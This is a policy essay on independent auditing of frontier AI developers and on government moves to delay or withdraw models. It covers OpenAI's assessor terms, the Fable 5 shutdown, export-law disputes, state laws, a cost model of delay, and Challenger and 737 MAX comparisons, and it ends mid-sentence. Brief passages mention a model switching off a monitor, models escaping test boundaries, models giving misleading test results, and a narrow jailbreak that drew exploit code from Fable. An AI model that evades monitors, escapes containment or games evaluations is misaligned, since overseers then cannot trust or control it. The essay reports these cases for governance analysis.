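Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its researchers can see code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because of technical difficulties. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

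Apollo can talk to employees OpenAI has approved, but cannot freely publish what they say. Suppose an engineer mentions that a model switched off a monitor last month. Apollo can report this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A refusal might make OpenAI look bad, but readers would have to guess why OpenAI refused.

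OpenAI must also approve the staff that Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. This rule is easy to adopt, and it is useful because a company will find it harder to refuse a reasonable request if the public will read about the refusal.

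The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because Transluce could not tell the public what it found about a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But it will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt releases. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The committee appears to have no analysts of its own, so an unredacted outside report could help it more than another briefing from management.

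None of the November assessments is mainly about how OpenAI approves a launch. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do about eight weeks of follow-up work in early 2027, partly on how test results inform release decisions, but they have not finalised the details.

### The dispute over "employee-level" access

Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. Her comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report.

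The harshest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly abandon. Another, Mikita Balesni, said he had seen auditors negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had promised much more. The three have an obvious grievance, but the published terms support their main point.

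Thezvi also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. I find this objection at least as important. An assessor could evaluate a model's behaviour very well without learning whether the company had skipped a required review.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

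The access is deeper than most testers get before a launch, and starting with pilots is a sensible way to find out what goes wrong. But the lack of a standard does not explain why OpenAI gave less than its chief executive had promised. Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier, so broader access was possible. OpenAI is, however, working with four organisations with different skills, while Anthropic has opened its highest tier to only one. It is also too early to compare results.

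### Proposals for stronger audits

In 2025, Homewood and colleagues proposed that outsiders regularly review whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They compared options for who would do the reviews, what the reviewers would see, how much the reviewers would publish and how the findings would affect development and deployment. Such a reviewer could discover that a company skipped a test or launched a model without sign-off. The review would not show whether the framework itself was strict enough, so a company with weak rules could pass easily.

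Anthropic already commissions a yearly check of whether it followed its main procedures. OpenAI could add the same check to its assessments without revealing much about how it trains models, because most of the evidence would be approvals, dates and test records.

Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's policy research, now heads AVERI, an organisation for auditing frontier AI that launched in January 2026. Its founding framework had 47 co-authors and defined four AI Assurance Levels for grading audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). At the lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At the highest, they check the developer continuously, with methods meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive them.

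If these grades were published, customers and regulators would know roughly how much confidence to place in an outside assessment. Today a company can call either a six-week pilot or a long-term inspection with full access an "independent assessment". Even a high grade wouldn't give auditors power over a release unless the company or a government made passing the audit a condition of launch.

Developers can take smaller steps in the meantime. The day before Anthropic announced its arrangement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Transluce will describe its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If every assessor did this, readers could at least compare the conditions.

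### Secrecy, security and too few assessors

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. The facts most useful for judging how dangerous a model is may also show how to build it, so publishing them could help a careless competitor catch up. McCandlish's argument therefore has some merit, even though secrecy also benefits Anthropic commercially.

This is a reason to limit what assessors publish, but a much weaker reason to limit what they see. When assessors withhold evidence, the public has to trust their judgment. That is a lot to ask when the evidence is ambiguous, and METR said that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. A second group of outsiders could read the same confidential material and say whether they agree with the first group's conclusions. The public still wouldn't see the evidence, but someone would be more likely to notice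 an evaluator's mistake.

Testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that learns them may train its next model on them and raise its score without making it safer. MINT Research describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark in which the secure computation took just over a minute. In a related post, researchers at Google DeepMind wrote that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expected this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. The technique suits a fixed set of questions, but it would not help an assessor who needs to read a company's training records.

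A more practical objection is that every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. Embedded assessors reduce this risk if they work on the developer's devices and in its offices, as they do at Anthropic and will at OpenAI.

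A model can also escape from a test. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that tests run by two of its outside partners had allowed models to act beyond the intended boundaries. But OpenAI's own tests had led to the attack on Hugging Face, so keeping the work in-house does not guarantee safety. Anyone who tests a model with weakened safeguards needs an environment that can contain it.

The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how advanced models can produce misleading test results, but hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it. Many people with that knowledge have worked for a developer. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which are sensible but further reduce the number of eligible evaluators.

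Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Krell replied that large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of records to draw on (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expected six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

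Because there are so few evaluators, the same ones work for several developers. METR now has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, and it tests both companies' models before release. Sharing an evaluator makes comparisons easier, but a blind spot at METR would affect both companies. ITPro reported that misconfigurations by a single testing firm, Irregular, led to incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

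More money will help organisations like METR hire, though new staff need time to learn the work. Developers can also avoid using scarce experts where other professionals would do. A biosecurity group can judge a chapter on weapons, and an experienced auditor with little knowledge of machine learning can check whether a company obtained a required sign-off before launch.

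## Governments that delay or withdraw a model

Unlike outside testers, who can only criticise a release, a government can stop it. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of a third, although it had no published standard for either action.

### Claude Fable 5: launched on Tuesday, offline by Friday

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It also gave a small group of trusted organisations the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, called Claude Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic set these to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would usually reach only harmless material.

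According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had also told the government about the launch several times without hearing an objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

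Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower trick that got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and that they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

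Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to a Politico report relayed in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details.

Anthropic didn't comply, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He forbade the company to give foreign nationals access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality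 in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised that the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, a US official told Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The shutdown appears to be the first time Washington has forced a commercial AI product offline, according to Stan (2026) in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

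### The dispute over the evidence

The government cited national security as its reason. Officials feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards, and Fortune (2026) also mentioned reports of concern about unauthorised Chinese access.

Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It argued that if that were enough for a recall, no leading developer could launch a new model. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

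Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws. Every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one example of attack code.

Outside specialists mostly agreed with the company, which had an interest in this result. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its findings. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Other cybersecurity experts told the administration in an open letter that leading models from other companies had the same issue.

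A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing body.

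That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic may have summarised CAISI's opinion too favourably, or CAISI may have thought the safeguards were excellent but still not good enough for such a capable model. The government could also have had intelligence it was unwilling to share. But the public evidence supports Anthropic on the narrower question of whether Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers anything new.

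### How access returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show officials that it had dealt with the problem. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) told the company its first changes were not good enough, and the heads of various agencies gradually approved a revised version.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for organisations on an approved list and for its own foreign employees, while Fable stayed offline. The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

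Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests, so it's unclear how much protection the classifier added.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Public access to Fable resumed on 1 July. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No law required him to approve the model.

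Anthropic promised to give government evaluators expanded early access to future models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to let them test the safeguards. It also promised staff and computing power for joint work, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Kessler told the committee that such letters don't need the usual review by other departments, and that this one had not gone through it.

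Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the legal basis is doubtful. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Using Fable may also not count as an "export". Under the regulations, a company can export technology without sending it abroad by releasing it to a foreigner in the United States. But someone who uses Fable sends a request and gets an answer, without ever receiving the model's weights or code. Commerce's own bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology.

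Commerce could reply that users can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation, by training another model on its answers. According to the essay, this is unpersuasive because the same regulations don't treat the machine-readable form of a program as a release of technology, even though a skilled person can reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on 23 June.

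Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what criteria he had used, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, whether the government had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when the public could use the model again. A company that wants to comply would need to know all of this before it launches a model.

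### GPT-5.6: approved customer by customer

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 when the government withdrew Fable. The company had been showing the model to officials for a month, and Sam Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer.

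Two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Cyber Director's office, asked for the restriction. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to Altman to make sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

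OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June with about 20 partners. Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz reported. OpenAI sent officials a list of names and received feedback. OpenAI executives said they could not share how the White House made its choices, according to the WIRED article *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

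Altman wrote in the memo that this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The company cooperated because it thought doing so was the best way to get a wider release.

OpenAI's own framework did not require it to restrict the model like this, because OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, was below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce one that worked. However, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also planned two more weeks of testing by people before the wider launch. The restriction may therefore have delayed the launch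 less than it seemed to.

Altman hoped to release GPT-5.6 to everyone a "couple of weeks later". It was still on hold on 3 July, so the government's restriction lasted at least a week.

OpenAI's customers faced less disruption than Anthropic's because they had not yet built products on GPT-5.6 that could stop working. But OpenAI had less to challenge because it had agreed to a request. Anthropic had a letter that cited particular laws, and a court could decide whether Lutnick had read them correctly.

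### The June executive order

Ten days before the Fable directive, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these main parts:

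1. The government develops a classified set of tests of what AI models can do in cybersecurity. The director of the NSA uses them to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

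The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public may have to wait longer. The law firm A&O Shearman pointed out that the order includes no criteria for choosing the partners. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified threshold with the European Union's public criteria for classifying AI. The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but it could publish roughly how dangerous a model has to be to meet the threshold.

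Trump also stated in the order that nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for releasing AI models. Elsewhere in the order, he left agencies' powers under other laws untouched and ruled out any right that a company could enforce in court, so the disclaimer does not guarantee that companies can release whatever they like. Lutnick relied on export law, so he did not break the order, and Anthropic could not have used the disclaimer to stop him.

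### How voluntary the process is

The process did not yet exist in June. The White House said it had completed the framework in August, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) described it as "built behind closed doors".

A company can legally decline to take part in the executive branch's AI review. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security firm Black Duck argued in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that voluntary review is "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress". He saw no obvious basis in existing national security law for forcing a developer to submit a model.

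When a House member asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's process. An administration official had already told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. Another person familiar with the matter called this a "de-facto licensing regime". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was repurposing old legal powers into a "backdoor licensing regime".

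I think the critics are right about the most capable models. A company that refuses a review risks an order that could take its product off the market for weeks, even if a court later finds the order unlawful. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but it decided to cooperate two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. For weaker models, the process may be as voluntary as Trump said.

Cooperating with government testing also does not guarantee that a model will stay available. Anthropic let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch, and the government still withdrew the model. A company could reasonably doubt that taking part benefits it unless the government commits to standing by its findings when nothing important has changed.

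### What the European Union can do

The European Union has the clearest legal power to withdraw a model. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.

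The EU AI Act does not require developers to get permission before launching a general-purpose AI model, but the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

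The Commission will usually act after a launch, when there is something to investigate. By then it would be too late to recall a model whose weights are public.

### What American states require

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety information but does not let the state refuse a release. A developer must publish a safety framework and, by the time it releases a new frontier model, a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but it does not have to use any. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on other law, including public nuisance, so a court might still impose conditions that SB 53 doesn't.

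New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced most of that text with rules modelled on California's. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the New York and California laws by requiring outside audits.

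Two other California measures, both introduced in 2025, concern the people who check AI systems. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and developers with a certificate would get some protection if sued over harm. But certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient. Anyone can currently claim to be an AI auditor, and AB 1405 would help with this by making auditors register with the state. It would also give the public a way to report misconduct.

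States might lose these powers. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an external auditor or evaluator check it too, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

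Under the Accord, the companies did not agree to wait for the auditor's approval before a launch. The Accord also does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Its signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

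CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines that officials set when they met the signatories on 3 December. The companies are to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. Four weeks is very little time to hire a good auditor when qualified people are scarce. A company could meet the deadline by signing a narrow contract with whoever is available.

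The US government is still deciding what it wants. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that a new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. Trump announced the group on 4 October, so the report should be due around the beginning of February.

| Rule | Review before release | Independent reviewer | Power to stop a release | Start date |
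|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer tests models with systemic risk; no approval needed | Commission can appoint experts | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developer publishes its own assessment by launch | Not required | None | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Optional certification | Private body designated by the state | None | Proposed in 2025 |
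| California AB 1405, as introduced | None | Registration of AI auditors | None | Proposed in 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Not required | None | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer follows its safety framework | Audits of compliance | No approval requirement known | Not confirmed |
| US executive order | Voluntary, up to 30 days | Government agencies | None under the order itself | Signed 2 June 2026; framework completed in August |
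| US export controls | None required | None required | Commerce can demand a licence for foreign users, though the legal basis is disputed | Used against Anthropic on 12 June 2026 |
| White House Accord | Company's own controls | Auditor or evaluator hired by the company | None | Signed 29 September 2026; auditors due by 31 December |

### Testing, licensing or neither

People who want compulsory testing can point out that American developers still give outside evaluators access voluntarily. A law could give evaluators a fixed period to test the final version of every sufficiently capable model. It would also protect a careful company from losing customers to a rival that skips the tests.

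OpenAI supports compulsory evaluation but not compulsory approval. The government would learn what a model could do, and the company would still decide whether to release it. This suits OpenAI, but it is also a reasonable response to uncertainty about the tests. If evaluators often can't tell how dangerous a model is, there's a case for requiring them to report what they know before giving them the power to block a release.

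The case for licensing is that evaluators may find a serious danger that the developer disputes. In June, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable for about a day, and it refused until the government gave it a legal order. Anthropic may well have been right, but a company that was wrong could be just as confident, and a critical report would not stop it. Licensing would also settle the matter before customers come to depend on a model.

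One objection to delaying or withdrawing a model is that people who would benefit from it lose access. Moussouris argued that defenders need the kind of help that Amazon's researchers got from Fable, and a delay leaves them with worse tools. Another objection is that American rules don't bind developers elsewhere. Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable, so an attacker could have used it while Fable was offline. The second objection is weaker for a model well ahead of its foreign rivals, because a few months' delay might give defenders time to prepare.

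Another objection is that officials could use a licence to punish a company they dislike. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. I know of no evidence that this dispute led to the Fable directive, and the government also restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later. But without published criteria, the government can't easily show Anthropic's supporters that the dispute played no part.

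### What each rule would have changed in June

Compulsory testing would probably have made little difference to Fable. Two governments had already tested its safeguards, and Anthropic had said publicly that someone would find jailbreaks. The two sides had no agreed way to decide how severe a jailbreak must be to justify a recall.

OpenAI's proposal would formally have let it launch GPT-5.6 after the government's tests. But if officials disliked the results, the Commerce Department could still have threatened to use its export powers, leaving OpenAI in the same position as in June. For the proposal to work, Congress would also have to say when the government may still intervene.

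Under a licensing law, the argument over Fable would have happened before the launch, so customers would not have suddenly lost access to it. But a bad decision could also have been harder to notice, because fewer people would have defended a model they had never used. When Fable disappeared, users complained and security experts wrote to the administration.

Licensing and recalls both need a published standard. Anthropic is developing a proposed standard for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover.

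Amazon's technique would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests are right, and probably low on the second. It might score high on the other two, because asking a model to read a program and fix its flaws takes little skill. People could therefore disagree about the total. I would give the first question the most weight, because an easy technique does little harm if it only gets an attacker what a weaker model already offers.

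The government could adopt a standard like this without publishing its classified tests. It could also keep an emergency power to suspend a model for, say, three days. After that, a named official would have to give written reasons, and the company could appeal to a judge with access to the secret evidence. In Fable's case, officials would have had to defend the order by 15 June.

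## Evidence from other fields on in-house and independent approval

Two people can agree about how dangerous a model is and still disagree about whether to release it, because one of them may lose money from a delay or have to pay for only a small part of any harm. Little direct evidence shows how much these financial interests affect release decisions in AI. However, researchers and investigators have studied the results of dividing approval between insiders and outsiders in spaceflight, aviation, pollution control and medicine.

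### A simple model of delay

Suppose a developer could postpone a launch to do more tests. The delay would cost an amount C. The tests would reveal problems that the developer could fix, which would lower the probability of a serious harm by Δp. That harm would cost L, but the person deciding counts only a share of it, s, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For that person, the delay is worth its cost if

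Δp × L × s > C

In an invented example, C is $200 million and L is $10 billion. A developer that would bear a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, counts only $1 billion of it, so it delays only if the tests would cut the probability of harm by more than 20 percentage points. A reviewer who counts all of the harm delays if the tests would cut the probability by more than 2 points. A reviewer who ignores C delays whenever the tests would reduce the risk at all.

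If the tests would cut the probability of harm by 5 percentage points, the $200 million delay would prevent an expected $500 million of harm. The developer counts only $50 million of that benefit, so it launches without delay, even if it has read the evidence correctly. Embedded assessors can correct a company's estimate of the risk, but they don't change how much of the harm it would have to pay for, whereas liability and fines can.

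The gap between the developer's threshold and the reviewer's grows with the size of the disaster, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If L were $100 billion and the developer could still lose only $1 billion, the developer's threshold would stay at 20 points and the reviewer's would fall to 0.2.

The strictest reviewer is not necessarily the best one. A reviewer who ignores C would take a useful model away from everyone over a trivial flaw, which is roughly what Anthropic accused the government of doing with the Fable 5 directive. A reviewer who counts everything should also count what customers lose while they wait. If that came to another $800 million, the reviewer's threshold would rise much closer to the developer's.

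| Who decides | Harm counted | Cost of delay counted | Fall in probability needed to justify a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $1 billion | $200 million | More than 20 points |
| Reviewer who counts all the harm | $10 billion | $200 million | More than 2 points |
| Reviewer who also counts customers' losses | $10 billion | $1 billion | More than 10 points |
| Reviewer who ignores the cost of delay | $10 billion | Nothing | Any fall at all |

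The model assumes that everyone knows Δp, which is usually the hardest number to estimate, and the developer's staff may estimate it better than an outsider with better incentives. It treats a company as one person who cares only about money, although many employees would be horrified to cause a disaster even if it cost them nothing. It also leaves out competitors and cheaper options such as a limited release.

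### Challenger: engineers asked to prove the danger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape.

NASA's approval process required contractors to certify their own parts in writing, after which managers at successively higher levels reviewed the shuttle's readiness. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had followed this procedure, but that top managers had not heard about the most important problem.

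Morton Thiokol made the boosters. The day before the launch, its engineers learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight hot gas had got past a seal. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended that NASA not launch with O-rings colder than 53°F.

Thiokol was talking to its customer, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager there, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he also said he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He thought NASA might have to wait until April under such a rule.

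The managers at Marshall also argued on technical grounds that cold was not obviously to blame, because soot had got past a seal on a flight at 75°F too. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the used boosters, answered that the colder flight had leaked much more, but he couldn't quantify his concern when someone on the call asked him to.

Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, a senior vice president, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision to recommend the launch.

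The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position against its engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason disputed this, testifying that the comments from Marshall had made little difference to his thinking. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. The sequence of events is well documented because people on both sides described it to the commission, but the commission inferred the motive. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says that the commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident.

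Lund's explanation is the most useful part of the testimony for anyone designing a review. Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that Boisjoly could not have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them did not fail.

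Mulloy and his manager, Stanley Reinartz, considered the matter settled and did not tell the officials above them in the launch chain. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. Those officials had also missed an earlier warning. NASA had imposed a formal launch constraint in July 1985 after seal damage on a previous flight, and Mulloy had waived it six times in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the faulty joint, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a risk of flying.

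Challenger is often cited as an argument for outside review, although the engineers who rightly opposed the launch worked for the booster manufacturer. NASA was outside the company and had full power to stop the launch, but its managers argued for going ahead. They had a schedule to keep and needed the boosters to fly. A reviewer therefore must not depend on the product or on the company that makes it. This is a problem for governments that review AI models, because their agencies also want to use them.

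AI companies can easily reverse the burden of proof in the same way. For example, when OpenAI gave its staff one week to test GPT-4o in May 2024, only an alarming result would have changed the plan. Thiokol's engineers had proposed a better rule, that NASA should not fly in conditions outside its experience. An AI developer could similarly refuse to give a model more tools or access than it had in tests.

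That rule would be harder to apply to AI. Temperature is a single number that anyone can measure, but there is no agreed scale for how much a new model differs from the last one. The delay could also be longer. Thiokol first suggested postponing the launch until noon or the afternoon, whereas testing a model properly may take weeks. However, a developer that hosts its model can still withdraw it after release, which NASA could not do with Challenger after launch.

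### The 737 MAX: a regulator that borrowed the manufacturer's staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new type of airliner before airlines can use it. For more than 50 years it has delegated part of this work, because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA has too few people to check everything. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, some of its employees, called authorized representatives, checked parts of the design on the FAA's behalf.

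The FAA delegated more certification tasks as the project went on. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft.

Two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both aircraft had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had let MCAS act on a single sensor, and in both crashes a faulty sensor triggered it.

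Several authorized representatives had known about problems with MCAS:

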